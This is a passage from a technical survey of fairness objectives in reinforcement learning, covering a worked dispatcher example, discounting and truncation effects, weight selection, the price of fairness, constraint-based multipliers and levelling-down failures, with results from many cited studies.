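The fixed-denominator reward greatly improved service for the worst-served region. In one setting with three vehicles, a region placed a fifth of the orders, and a policy that maximised output served 5 per cent of that region's orders. The policy trained on this reward, with equal weight on fairness and output, served 46 per cent of them, while the total number of orders served fell by 6.2 per cent. In another three-vehicle setting, it served 81 per cent more orders than a simple rule that refuses further orders from a region once its service rate reaches a cap, and its lowest regional rate was 19 percentage points higher. Unlike the rule, which depends only on past service, the learned policy also takes expected future orders into account.

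Applied to the dispatcher, the new reward would count the benefit of each slot that goes to the group currently behind, so its total can differ from the worst-off bonus. Suppose ties count as A being behind. If the dispatcher kept the groups as level as possible all day and ended at (12, 12), the fairness reward would total 24. If it served A four times and then B six times, the final outcomes would be the same but the reward would total 15. Splitting the worst-off bonus into exact increments would give 12 in both cases. The new reward therefore also favours balance during the day. That may well be desirable, but a designer should adopt it deliberately, not only to make training more stable.

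### Avoiding the delayed bonus

Another option is to leave training unchanged and adjust the finished policy's choices. Kumar and Yeoh do this in their work on payoff vectors with GIFF, a general incentives-based framework for fairness. GIFF starts with Q-values from a system trained only for efficiency. For each possible action, it adds the expected benefit to the recipient's running total and calculates how much the fairness score would rise. A central allocator then maximises a weighted sum of the original Q-values and these *fairness gains*.

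Suppose the dispatcher has one slot left, with A's total at 12 and B's at 10. Serving A would add 3 to A's total but leave the lower total at 10, while serving B would add 2 to B's total and raise the lower total to 12. With equal weights on efficiency and fairness, serving A is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and serving B is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so B gets the slot.

These gains can fail to capture the benefit of an agent giving something up. In one test, four agents share a job that only one can hold at a time, over 100 steps, and each handover loses a step of output. If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100 and the others get nothing. In the best fair plan, each agent holds the job for 24 steps, for a total of 96. With measures such as α-fair welfare, taking the job always has a positive fairness gain, so the current holder would never leave. GIFF corrects for this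 by comparing the holder's gain with the average gain if another agent took the job instead. With a suitable weight on the correction, GIFF came close to the best fair plan.

Kumar and Yeoh stress that GIFF found this plan without being given the episode's length. But they found the right weights by trying many combinations, so the evaluation runs supplied some of the information about later steps that GIFF lacked. Their guarantees also assume that the Q-values predict benefits perfectly. Q-values from a system trained for efficiency may be unreliable for neighbourhoods it has rarely served, which are often the ones the designer wants to help.

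In a simulation of 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan using real data, GIFF also balanced fairness and service better than the earlier ridesharing method of Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh. A variant of the earlier method that rewarded improvements in fairness but ignored setbacks did even worse for drivers. At high fairness weights, it left their workloads more unequal than no adjustment did.

If the designer can simulate the whole allocation process with smooth formulas, reinforcement learning may not be necessary. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) trains a network to divide resources in proportions. It runs the network through a full sequence of demands, then works backwards from the final score to calculate how each allocation affected it, which solves the credit problem directly. This method suits divisible resources such as computing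 time better than hospital beds, because a small change in the network's output usually has no effect on who gets a bed and only occasionally gives it to a different patient.

### What discounting does to a late bonus

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus that arrives 200 steps later is multiplied by 0.99^200, or about 0.13. Suppose the dispatcher's day has 200 slots and the worst-off bonus, with λ = 1, arrives one step after the last. At the first slot, serving A instead of B brings 1 more unit immediately. Serving B adds 2 units to the final bonus, but these are worth only 0.27 after discounting. An optimal policy would serve B in the first slot only if λ exceeded 3.7, compared with 0.5 without discounting.

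The best policy under the discounted objective therefore serves A for the first 132 slots and B for the last 68, so B waits for about two thirds of the day. The outcomes are (396, 136), compared with (240, 240) for the best policy without discounting. A designer who copied γ = 0.99 from another project would weaken the bonus considerably without changing λ.

Multiplying the bonus by 7.5 would restore its nominal size at the first slot but make it far too large at the last. With a gap penalty at λ = 0.6, giving A a unit in a late slot would then lower the score, which the designer had chosen a λ below 1 to prevent. Splitting the bonus into exact potential-based instalments doesn't help either, because their discounted sum is still the discounted final bonus.

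Setting γ = 1 removes the distortion and is safe in principle when episodes have a fixed length. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) found that a standard algorithm often became unstable at γ = 1 if the program couldn't see how much time was left. The same state led to high returns early in an episode and low returns near its end, and the program couldn't tell the two cases apart. Adding the remaining time to the state improved both performance and stability. For the dispatcher, this means including the number of slots left as well as the running totals.

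Another option is to use plain differences in the fairness score, as Kumar and Yeoh do in their fading-memory experiment. Each increment is discounted from the moment it occurs, so B's benefit keeps its full extra weight relative to A's at every slot. Plain differences also favour raising the lower total early. This changes the objective, but it may suit a designer who cares how long people wait.

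### Fairness to people who wait

Even without discounting, a bonus based on final totals does not depend on who was served first. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways to send 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months, with 40,000 going to each. The first sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B. The second sends each country 10,000 every month.

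| End of month | Totals under the first plan (A, B) | Lower total | Totals under the second plan (A, B) | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000, 0 | 0 | 10,000, 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 40,000, 0 | 0 | 20,000, 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 40,000, 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000, 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 40,000, 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000, 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Average | | 15,000 | | 25,000 |

Both plans end at (40,000, 40,000), so they score equally on any measure of final totals. But under the first plan, country B has no vaccine for the first two months, and people there may fall ill or die while they wait. COVAX, the international programme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its algorithm used past allocations as one of its inputs.

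*Periodic fairness* scores the running totals at regular intervals, such as every month, and combines the results. *Anytime fairness* scores them after every step. Alamdari and colleagues also define *bounded fairness*, which uses checkpoints that depend on events, such as each million doses delivered. Unlike the per-step objective in the previous section, anytime fairness scores the running totals, so it can reward serving B after A.

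The designer also has to decide how to combine the checks. Averaging them, as in the table, gives early service more weight because an early dose counts at every later check. Taking the lowest check would be stricter, and would score both vaccine plans on their first month. Neither method distinguishes a plan that favours A throughout from one that favours A at first and B later. To let those periods balance out, Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up how far each country is above or below the average at each check, and only then computing a score.

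In the delivery study, the service gap between regions widened from the second quarter of the day onwards under the output-maximising policy, so customers in the worse-served region had to order early to have a reasonable chance of service. Chen and colleagues' fairness reward raised the lowest regional service rate most in the last three quarters, when vehicles were scarcer.

### When the process continues after the episode

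*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes *termination*, where an episode ends because the process itself ends, from *truncation*, where it ends because the designer needed to stop the simulation somewhere. A racing program whose episodes terminate after ten laps should learn to drive the best ten laps, but if the episodes are only truncated there, it should learn to drive as if the race continued.

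If training treats an artificial cut-off as a real end, the policy learns to ignore what comes afterwards. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible in a fixed time. Near the end, it learned to throw itself forward, which gained some distance but left it unable to continue. Similarly, a hospital policy trained on one-month episodes with a fairness bonus might earn a high bonus by clearing one group's waiting list in the last week, using staff and supplies needed the following month. The resulting shortage would not reduce the bonus because it would occur after the episode ended.

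If group B ends one month far behind, resetting the running totals starts the next month at (0, 0), and the policy gets no reward for making up the shortfall. This is appropriate if the designer wants to measure fairness within each month. Otherwise, the totals should carry over, perhaps with older amounts gradually discounted to keep them bounded.

For processes that continue past the cut-off, Pardo and colleagues recommend *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed the cut-off instead of assuming there would be none. With this method, the hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes and could then hop for at least a million steps.

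Bootstrapping can erase a fairness bonus if the designer splits it into exact potential-based instalments. The estimate of future rewards then includes a deduction equal to the final potential, which cancels the bonus, as the 1999 theorem implies for an endless task. In a continuing service, the designer can instead reward the level of fairness at regular checks, or use plain differences in the score of faded totals. Both reward the policy for keeping the groups balanced wherever the simulation stops.

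## The size of the bonus and its cost in total output

Once a policy can learn from the fairness bonus, the weight λ determines how far the bonus changes its behaviour. For exactly optimal policies, raising λ never reduces fairness or increases output, but both may stay the same over a wide range of weights or change all at once.

### What a larger weight guarantees

Take two weights, with λ_1 smaller than λ_2. Suppose policy 1 is best at λ_1 and policy 2 is best at λ_2, and write E and F for each policy's efficiency and fairness. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight, so

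E_1 + λ_1F_1 ≥ E_2 + λ_1F_2

E_2 + λ_2F_2 ≥ E_1 + λ_2F_1.

Adding the two lines cancels the efficiency terms and leaves (λ_2 − λ_1)(F_2 − F_1) ≥ 0. Since λ_2 is the larger weight, F_2 is at least as high as F_1, so fairness never falls as λ rises.

The first line also rearranges to E_1 − E_2 ≥ λ_1(F_2 − F_1). The right-hand side can't be negative, so efficiency never rises. The second line rearranges to E_1 − E_2 ≤ λ_2(F_2 − F_1). Setting λ_1 to zero makes policy 1 the efficient policy and gives a limit on the loss:

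efficiency lost ≤ λ × fairness gained.

At λ = 0.6, the dispatcher's worst-off bonus rises from 0 to 12 before weighting, so total output can fall by at most 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 units. It actually falls by 6. At λ = 1, the policy and the loss don't change, but the limit rises to 12. The limit predicts the loss poorly at high weights, but it is useful for checking a trained policy, as a later section explains.

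The proof only compares scores, so it holds for any fairness measure, whether the designer scores each episode or the average outcomes. It also holds if the policies come from a restricted set, such as those a particular network can represent, as long as each is the best in that set.

Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal. If each policy scores within ε of the best possible at its own weight, then by the same argument fairness could fall by up to 2ε/(λ_2 − λ_1) when the weight rises from λ_1 to λ_2. With ε = 0.3 and weights of 0.6 and 0.7, this limit is 6 units, half of the largest bonus the dispatcher can earn. A designer who compares two nearby weights may therefore see fairness fall only because training was imperfect.

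### Sudden and gradual responses

As shown earlier, when λ passes 0.5, the worst-off bonus changes the dispatcher's best policy from giving B no slots to giving it six. The change happens all at once because each of the six slots moved to B lowers total output by the same amount and raises the bonus by the same amount. Raising λ further doesn't change the policy, because a seventh slot for B would make A the worst-off group.

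If the bonus has diminishing gains, the dispatcher moves slots to B gradually as the bonus weight λ increases. Suppose the bonus is λ times the sum of log(1 + x) over the two group outcomes. Moving the first slot to B raises this sum by about 1.00, the second by 0.40, the third by 0.21, the fourth by 0.10 and the fifth by 0.03. Each move still reduces total output by 1 unit, so the dispatcher makes it only when λ times the increase in the sum exceeds 1.

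| Weight λ on the logarithmic bonus | Slots for B | Outcomes (A, B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.00 | 0 | 30, 0 | 30 |
| 1.00 to 2.52 | 1 | 27, 2 | 29 |
| 2.52 to 4.79 | 2 | 24, 4 | 28 |
| 4.79 to 9.55 | 3 | 21, 6 | 27 |
| 9.55 to 34.7 | 4 | 18, 8 | 26 |
| Above 34.7 | 5 | 15, 10 | 25 |

Weights of 2, 5 and 20 therefore move one, three and four slots. A designer who tried 10, 15, 20 and 30 would get the same policy each time and might conclude that the weight hardly matters. A better search starts with weights that differ by a factor of about three, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30, and then tries more values where the policy changes.

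The learned policy can be just as sensitive to the choice of welfare function. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, 2025) study a family of functions that runs from the average outcome to the lowest one, and warn that a small change in its parameter can produce a very different policy. They suggest giving decision-makers a small set of policies. For every function in the family, at least one policy in the set must achieve a chosen share of the best possible score. In a simulated public-health programme that picks people to contact, three policies were enough for a share of 60 per cent, and they favoured different age and education groups.

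A loose guarantee can leave out options that people would want to see. For the dispatcher, the equal policy scores 12 on every function in the family, and no policy can score more than 15, the average outcome under the efficient policy. The equal policy alone would therefore satisfy a guarantee of 80 per cent, and decision-makers would see only that option.

### Trade-offs that no weight selects

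Suppose the designer wants (21, 6), with seven slots for A and three for B. Under the worst-off bonus, this outcome is best only at λ = 0.5, where it ties with the six other ways of giving B between zero and six slots, so the reward does not steer training towards it in particular.

A fixed loss of output can rule out this outcome at every weight. Suppose a daily toll on vans entering B's district reduces the day's output by 2 units, however many slots B gets.

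| Slots (A, B) | Outcomes (A, B) | Output after the toll | Lower outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 30, 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 21, 6 | 25 | 6 |
| 4, 6 | 12, 12 | 22 | 12 |

The middle option scores higher than the efficient policy only if λ exceeds 5/6, and higher than the equal policy only if λ is below 1/2, so it is never the best policy at any weight. As λ passes 2/3, the best policy jumps from giving B nothing to giving B six slots.

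The weighted sum never selects the middle option because a mixture of the other two has a higher average output and the same average lower outcome. Using each of the other two on half of all days gives averages of 26 and 6, while the middle option gives 25 and 6. If only the averages matter, the designer loses nothing. But under the mixture B gets nothing on half of all days, and the designer may prefer to give B 6 units every day, even though average output is 1 unit lower.

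Capping the bonus solves this. If the bonus stops growing once the lower outcome reaches 6, giving B more than three slots adds nothing to it, and the optimum is (21, 6) for any λ above 5/6. The designer has to choose the cap, but "at least 6 units a day for each group" is easier to discuss with the people affected than a value of λ.

### How rescaling rewards changes the weight

Programmers often rescale rewards to suit a neural network. Multiplying the output rewards and the bonus by the same factor does not change the best policy. Rescaling only one of them changes the effective λ, even though the λ set in the code stays the same.

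Suppose the worst-off bonus has a weight of λ = 0.3, which is too small to help B. If a programmer divides the slot rewards by 3, so that the largest becomes 1, but leaves the bonus in its original units, the effect is the same as raising λ to 0.9, and B gets six slots. If the programmer instead divides only the bonus by 12, so that it lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.6 has the effect of 0.05, and B gets nothing.

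Clipping, which cuts off any reward outside a range such as −1 to 1, can do more damage. It would make a slot for A and a slot for B each worth 1 and limit the final bonus to 1. With λ = 0.6, any full day in which each group got at least one slot would then earn the highest possible score.

Episode length matters too if the fairness measure has a fixed range, as the Jain index does. Doubling the number of slots doubles the output at stake but not the index, so the weight needed to change the dispatcher's policy rises from almost 11 to about 21. The worst-off bonus grows with output, so the weight it needs stays at 0.5.

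One safeguard is to record λ as an exchange rate in the original units, meaning the amount of output to give up for one more unit of the fairness measure. The designer can then recalculate λ whenever the rewards change.

### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the share of total output lost by moving from the most efficient policy to the fair one:

1 − (output of the fair policy / output of the efficient policy).

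For the dispatcher, the equal policy produces a total output of 24, which is 20 per cent below the maximum of 30. The policy that maximises Nash welfare, with outcomes of (15, 10), produces 25, about 17 per cent below the maximum.

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) proved upper bounds on this loss for n parties. The loss is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under *proportional fairness*, their term for maximising Nash welfare, and at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under *max-min fairness*, which raises the lowest outcome first.

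| Number of parties | Limit for proportional fairness | Limit for max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

These limits assume that the set of possible outcomes is convex, meaning that any blend of two possible outcomes is also possible. They also assume that all parties have the same maximum, which is the most a party could receive if the allocation served it alone.

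Suppose the most efficient outcomes for A and B are (6, 3), and each further unit for B takes 2 units from A. B could reach 6 if A received nothing, so both have a maximum of 6. Raising the lower outcome as far as possible gives (4, 4), which reduces the total from 9 to 8, a loss of 11.1 per cent.

The dispatcher's groups have unequal maxima, 30 and 20, so these limits don't apply, and its losses of 20 and 17 per cent are well above them. Making the slots divisible wouldn't reduce these losses, because the fair outcomes would be the same. With unequal maxima, the loss can be close to 100 per cent even for two groups. If slots were divisible and a full slot for B yielded only 0.1 units, equal outcomes would give each group about 0.97 units, and the dispatcher would lose about 94 per cent of its output.

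The loss in total output also depends on how output is measured. If the designer measured each group's benefit as a share of its own maximum, every slot would add one tenth to the total, whichever group received it, so sharing the slots would not reduce it. A published loss therefore means little unless the measure of output is reported with it.

### When decisions change people's prospects

The loss in total output can shrink over time if serving a group makes serving that group more productive later. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies this with a lender and two groups of applicants. People with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. Repayment earns the lender a profit and raises the borrower's score, while default loses the lender money and lowers the score. The fairness rule limits the difference between the groups'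 average scores after lending.

They define the price as the worst case over all problems of this kind, whereas the dispatcher's price describes one problem. If the lender makes only one round of decisions, the worst-case price approaches 100 per cent as the tolerance approaches zero, even when the groups' starting scores are almost identical. This is partly because good loans raise scores. If the gap is already at its limit and only group A has applicants worth lending to, the lender can stop the gap from widening only by refusing profitable loans.

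Jabbari and Wang show that a simple policy of investing in people whose scores are likely to improve can, over many rounds, narrow the gap between groups and bring the loss in total output close to zero. Some of these loans lose money at first, but the borrowers' scores tend to rise until lending to them is profitable, and the profits continue after the early losses have ended.

The dispatcher example shows the same effect if serving B eventually leads to a new depot. Suppose that after 20 days of the equal policy, a slot for B also yields 3 units. The dispatcher loses 6 units a day for 20 days, or 120 in total, and can then share the slots equally without losing output. The loss is 4 per cent of the efficient policy's output over 100 days, and 0.4 per cent over 1,000 days.

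Jabbari and Wang's guarantees depend on strong assumptions. In one version, everyone the lender might reasonably select must be very unlikely to default, and each success must cut a person's chance of failure by at least two thirds. In another, the lender observes many outcomes for each person before updating their score. This version allows for no loss of total output, but assumes that selecting anyone raises their score on average. The tolerance must also be wide enough to cover differences among people whom the lender would never select.

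Their simulation followed a million people for 100 rounds, with repayment probabilities that didn't satisfy the assumption about falling failure rates. The investment policy still narrowed the gap, and it earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit. That comparison measures the profit lost to short-sightedness more than the profit lost to fairness, because a lender that maximised profit over all 100 rounds would have reason to make those investments even without a fairness bonus.

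### Multiplying equality by output

Some designers combine fairness and output without an explicit λ. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an early example, used reinforcement learning to set taxes in a simulated economy. Four workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The most skilled earned about 22 coins per house and the least skilled about 11. A planner set tax rates ten times per episode and divided the revenue equally among the workers. The planner and workers learned at the same time, so workers could respond to higher taxes by working less.

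The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity was the total number of coins, and equality was 1 minus a version of the Gini coefficient that reaches 1 when one worker owns everything. Compared with an untaxed market, the learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. The objective was 16 per cent higher than under the next best system, which used a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Sharing all income equally gave nearly perfect equality but scored badly because productivity was much lower.

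Multiplying the total by equality gives the outcomes fixed weights, even though no one chooses a weight explicitly. With two groups, equality is 1 − (high − low)/(high + low), so the product is exactly twice the lower outcome. The dispatcher would therefore choose (12, 12), because A's extra benefit would add nothing to the product. With four workers, the product is 2 times the lowest holding of coins, plus 4/3 times the second lowest, plus 2/3 times the third lowest. The richest worker's coins have a weight of zero, but the planner still had a reason to keep that worker productive, because the others received a share of the taxes and sold materials to the builder.

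The planner's 11 per cent loss arises mainly because taxes discourage work, whereas the dispatcher loses output by giving slots to the group that benefits less from them. In a revised version of their paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) put the improvement over the Saez formula at 12 per cent in one four-worker setting and cautioned against applying conclusions from these simulations to real economies.

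### Setting the weight from a target

People may find it easier to agree on a minimum level of service than on a value of λ. The designer can then maximise output subject to a floor for each group and let the training algorithm find the weights. The standard method gives each group a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that the algorithm adjusts according to how far the group is from its floor:

new λ = old λ + step size × (floor − group outcome), or zero if that is negative.

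This rule, called a *dual update*, raises λ while the group's outcome is below its floor and lowers λ while the outcome is above it. Between updates, the policy trains on output plus λ times the group's outcome.

Suppose B's floor is 6 units and the step size is 0.01. At first B gets nothing, so λ rises by 0.06 per round. After nine rounds it reaches 0.54, and a slot for B becomes worth more than a slot for A. The bonus has no cap and doesn't depend on A's outcome, so the dispatcher gives all ten slots to B. B receives 20 units, 14 above the floor, and λ falls to 0.40. λ then fluctuates around 0.5. In the long run B gets all ten slots in about 30 per cent of rounds and none in the rest, so the average outcomes are 21 units for A and 6 for B.

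The floor holds on average and reduces total output by 3 units. But the last policy of the run gives one of the groups nothing, so it would be a bad choice to deploy. The average value of λ is more informative. It is 0.5, which means that each further unit for B reduces total output by half a unit, because A loses 1.5 units when B gains 1.

In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues apply a dual update to individual agents rather than groups. At the end of each episode, they calculate how much benefit would have to move between agents to even out the departures from a tolerance band around the average. The weight rises if this amount exceeds a budget. In one test, four agents took turns on a single server. With the COMA training algorithm, the update reduced the measure of inequity from 17.6 to 10.5, while use of the server fell only from 98 to 95 per cent.

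With another algorithm, WQMIX, adding the fairness penalty raised use of the server from 35 to 78 per cent and inequity from 0.05 to 9.1. A fairness penalty can't raise output if the policies trained with and without it are both exactly optimal. The algorithm must therefore have stopped far short of the most efficient policy when it trained without the penalty. The agents had been nearly equal because they all achieved little. A designer who compares a fair policy with a badly trained baseline may conclude that fairness doesn't reduce output, or even that it increases it.

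The update can limit the gap between groups instead of setting a minimum for each one. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) test this in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, using past records of reminders to collect prescriptions. The policy chooses when to send each message.

| Policy | Collection rate, women | Collection rate, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original timing | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
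| Optimised without a limit on the gap | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Optimised with a limit on the gap | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

Men gained 2 percentage points from the limit and women lost 1, so the overall loss was small. Guo and colleagues warn that a large multiplier can make the better-off group's weight negative, as the gap penalty does when λ exceeds 1. The policy would then be trained to harm that group. Capping the multipliers below 1 prevents this, but the gap may then stay above its target.

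### A floor for every group

Floors become harder to manage when groups overlap. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million combinations, too many to give each its own update. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator finds the group furthest below its floor and puts all the weight on it, or sets the weight to zero if every group meets its floor.

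Their simplest algorithm, FairFictRL, repeats this many times. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the average of the regulator's past weights, and the regulator responds to the average of the learner's past policies. The result is a mixture of all the learner's policies. In theory, the algorithm reaches a solution only in the limit, and in the worst case it may be extremely slow. Eaton and colleagues also give algorithms with better guarantees for some types of problem, but they used FairFictRL in their experiments because it is easy to implement.

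One test of FairFictRL used a small network in which a program moves between connected points. The points belong to three groups, and each visit earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the group. Without a minimum reward for each group, the best policy goes to a point worth 0.3 and stays there. With a minimum of 0.04 per step for each group, FairFictRL met all three minimums after a few rounds. Total reward fell as the minimum rose, until all the groups received the same amount.

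Ignoring travel gives a rough estimate of the loss. A floor of 0.04 requires spending 40 per cent of the time at points worth 0.1 and 20 per cent at points worth 0.2, which leaves 40 per cent for points worth 0.3. Total reward falls from 0.30 per step to 0.20, a loss of one third. Equal rewards for all three groups would reduce the total to about 0.16, a loss of 45 per cent.

The mixture meets the floors only on average, so its individual policies may leave some groups with nothing. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy can't make up for a shortfall under another. For the dispatcher, this is the same as capping B's bonus at its floor of 6 units. Any λ above 0.5 then selects (21, 6), and the dispatcher no longer alternates between all-A and all-B days.

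### Learned reward corrections

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single weight with a learned correction to the reward. It uses a *bisimulation metric*, which measures how differently a process treats two situations. The metric adds the difference in their immediate rewards to the discounted difference between the situations likely to follow. If the resulting distance is small for two people from different groups, their expected returns must also be close.

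Bisimulator compares people at corresponding points in each group's distribution, such as applicants with the median credit score. It learns a correction that depends on group membership and brings the matched people's rewards closer together. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the policy on the corrected reward, and the two steps alternate. A fuller version also changes the information given to the policy, for example by recording a larger rise in credit score when someone from the disadvantaged group repays a loan.

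A lending simulation measured the bank's profit and each group's *recall*, the share of people able to repay who received a loan. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training method | Bank's profit | Recall, advantaged group | Recall, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 3,869 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3,440 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| PPO with the reward correction only | 3,568 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

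The correction reduced profit by about 8 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the multiplier, and helped the disadvantaged group more. When repayment also depended on a hidden trait, the corrected policy earned slightly more than PPO alone. Recall doesn't count loans to people who default. A bank that approved everyone would have a recall of 1.00 for both groups, so recall doesn't show how selective the policies were.

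Matching rewards is also less reliable when groups compete for the same resource. A correction that added 1 unit to each slot for B would only create a tie, as at λ = 0.5, so (30, 0) would still be optimal. In the lending simulation, approving one applicant doesn't use up another's loan, so treating similar applicants equally is more effective.

Developers of language models can apply similar constraints earlier, when they train the *reward model* that scores the models' answers. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), the constraints limit how much the reward model's agreement with human preferences differs between demographic groups. Multipliers rise when a difference exceeds its limit. The method compares each group with one reference group instead of comparing every pair, so two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference can differ by up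 to 0.10. In a test that predicted employment from US census data, the version that equalised average predictions cut the difference between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Choi and colleagues also report less bias and fewer harmful answers from several language models, at the same or better quality.

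## How the fairness score can rise while the worst-off group gains nothing

By choosing a weight or a floor, the designer decides how much output to give up for fairness, but not whether group B gains anything. Several fairness scores also improve when A loses, or when fewer people in B ask for service. Either change may reduce output less than helping B would, in which case training can favour it.

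### When group B has no further use for slots

Suppose that on a quiet day A can use eight slots and B only two. The efficient policy now meets everyone's needs, with outcomes of (24, 4) and a total of 28. Taking a slot from A can't help B, because B already has all the slots it can use.

A gap penalty with λ = 1.5 gives these outcomes a score of 28 − 1.5 × 20 = −2. If the dispatcher leaves one of A's slots empty, the total falls by 3, but the gap also falls by 3, which adds 4.5 to the score. The net gain is 1.5, so the best policy keeps leaving A's slots unfilled until six are empty. The outcomes are then (6, 4), with a score of 10 − 1.5 × 2 = 7. This levelling down cuts total output from 28 to 10 and leaves B with the same 4 units as before.

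| Weight λ on the gap penalty | Useful slots (A, B) | Outcomes (A, B) | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8, 2 | 24, 4 | 28 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 2, 2 | 6, 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 to 7 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Above 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Above λ = 7, the dispatcher serves nobody, because that is the only way to make the two outcomes exactly equal. B then loses its 4 units as well.

The same penalty works well on a busy day, when both groups can use all ten slots. At λ = 1.5 it selects (12, 12), as the worst-off bonus does at λ = 1. A designer who tested the penalty only on busy days would miss the problem.

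This would not be visible in the training score either. Suppose training starts from a policy that gives A its eight slots and leaves the other two empty, for a score of −12. Giving those two slots to B raises the score to −2, and emptying six of A's slots then raises it to 7. The first 10 points come from helping B and the next 9 from harming A, but both appear only as a rise in the score.

Counting slots could be even more misleading. The dispatcher could fill the six empty slots by sending B vans that nobody there needs. The outcomes and the score would be the same, but the log would show ten slots in use, eight of them for B.

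A worst-off bonus never rewards levelling down, whatever its weight, because taking a unit from A lowers the total by 1 and can't raise the lower of the two outcomes. The same is true of Nash welfare and the other measures that meet the efficiency condition described earlier, but the Jain index fails that condition. A Jain bonus with a weight between about 60 and 162 would also choose (6, 4) here, and a larger weight would choose (3, 4).

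Online advertising has the same problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform that must show an important ad equally to men and women. When competition from other advertisers strongly affected who saw the ad, the platform's best way to comply was to show it to fewer men, which left men worse off without helping women. Also requiring the platform to show the ad as many times in total as before removed this levelling down and put the cost on the platform. A similar rule for the dispatcher would have to keep the total benefit fixed, because useless trips to B would satisfy a rule about the number of slots.

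Under a legal settlement, Meta runs a system to even out who sees certain ads. The system has no rule of this kind. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with real ads and reported that it reduced the differences the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities.

### A smaller gap in a poorer harvest

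La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in their simulated hospital. It adds a gap penalty to the standard algorithm PPO. One part of the penalty compares the groups' total rewards in the last episode, and the other compares the rewards the network predicts for them. Fair-PPO is the same as PPO when both parts are set to zero.

In a 2025 preprint, La Malfa and colleagues tested a fairness penalty in a harvest game. Some agents prefer red berries and others prefer blue, and each camp plants and ripens bushes of its own colour and obstructs its rivals. Half of the agents in each camp are impaired and can move only every second turn. The penalty was meant to narrow the reward gap between impaired and unimpaired agents.

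The fairest policy under the basic version of this penalty, called demographic parity, cut rewards by 56 per cent for unimpaired agents and 53 per cent for impaired ones. The gap between them fell by up to 50 to 60 per cent across settings, about as much as the rewards did. If both groups lose half their reward, the gap also halves, but the ratio between their rewards stays the same. By these figures, an impaired agent's reward rose by only about 7 per cent relative to an unimpaired agent's, and it fell by more than half in absolute terms.

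La Malfa and colleagues found this counterintuitive because they had expected only the unimpaired agents to give something up. They interpret it as a trade-off in which both groups make comparable sacrifices to reach parity, and they see it as an advantage that the burden doesn't fall on one group. But the penalty was supposed to help the impaired agents, and they lost half their harvest. This is levelling down for both groups, though a reader who saw only the gap between them would take it for success.

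A second version of the penalty compares a game in which no agent is impaired with the same game in which all are. Its fairest policy reduced rewards by 42 per cent for impaired agents and 38 per cent for unimpaired ones. Two milder settings raised rewards for both groups, in one case by 18 per cent for impaired agents and 5 per cent for unimpaired ones. This is possible because plain PPO trains each agent for its own reward, and agents that obstruct one another may leave a lot of fruit unpicked. A penalty that changes their behaviour can therefore benefit everyone. The milder settings left a larger gap than the harsher ones, so a designer who ranked policies by the gap alone would not have chosen them.

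The later version of La Malfa and colleagues' paper, published in 2026, compares Fair-PPO with two older methods. FEN, by Jiang and Lu, has a controller that switches between a policy trained for efficiency and others that explore fairer behaviour. SOTO, by Zimmer and colleagues, gives each agent one policy trained for its own interest and another trained for the group's α-fair welfare. In the harvest game, SOTO did about as well as Fair-PPO. FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate berries until the bushes ran out, and their average rewards were far lower.

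### Fewer patients, smaller gap

In the hospital simulation, 300 patients arrive during each twelve-hour day. The table gives averages over 500 test days. The last column gives the gap per 100 patients treated.

| Policy | Patients treated per day | Gap in reward | Gap per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, smallest gap | 69 | 5.31 | 7.7 |
| Fair-PPO, second setting | 106 | 6.62 | 6.3 |
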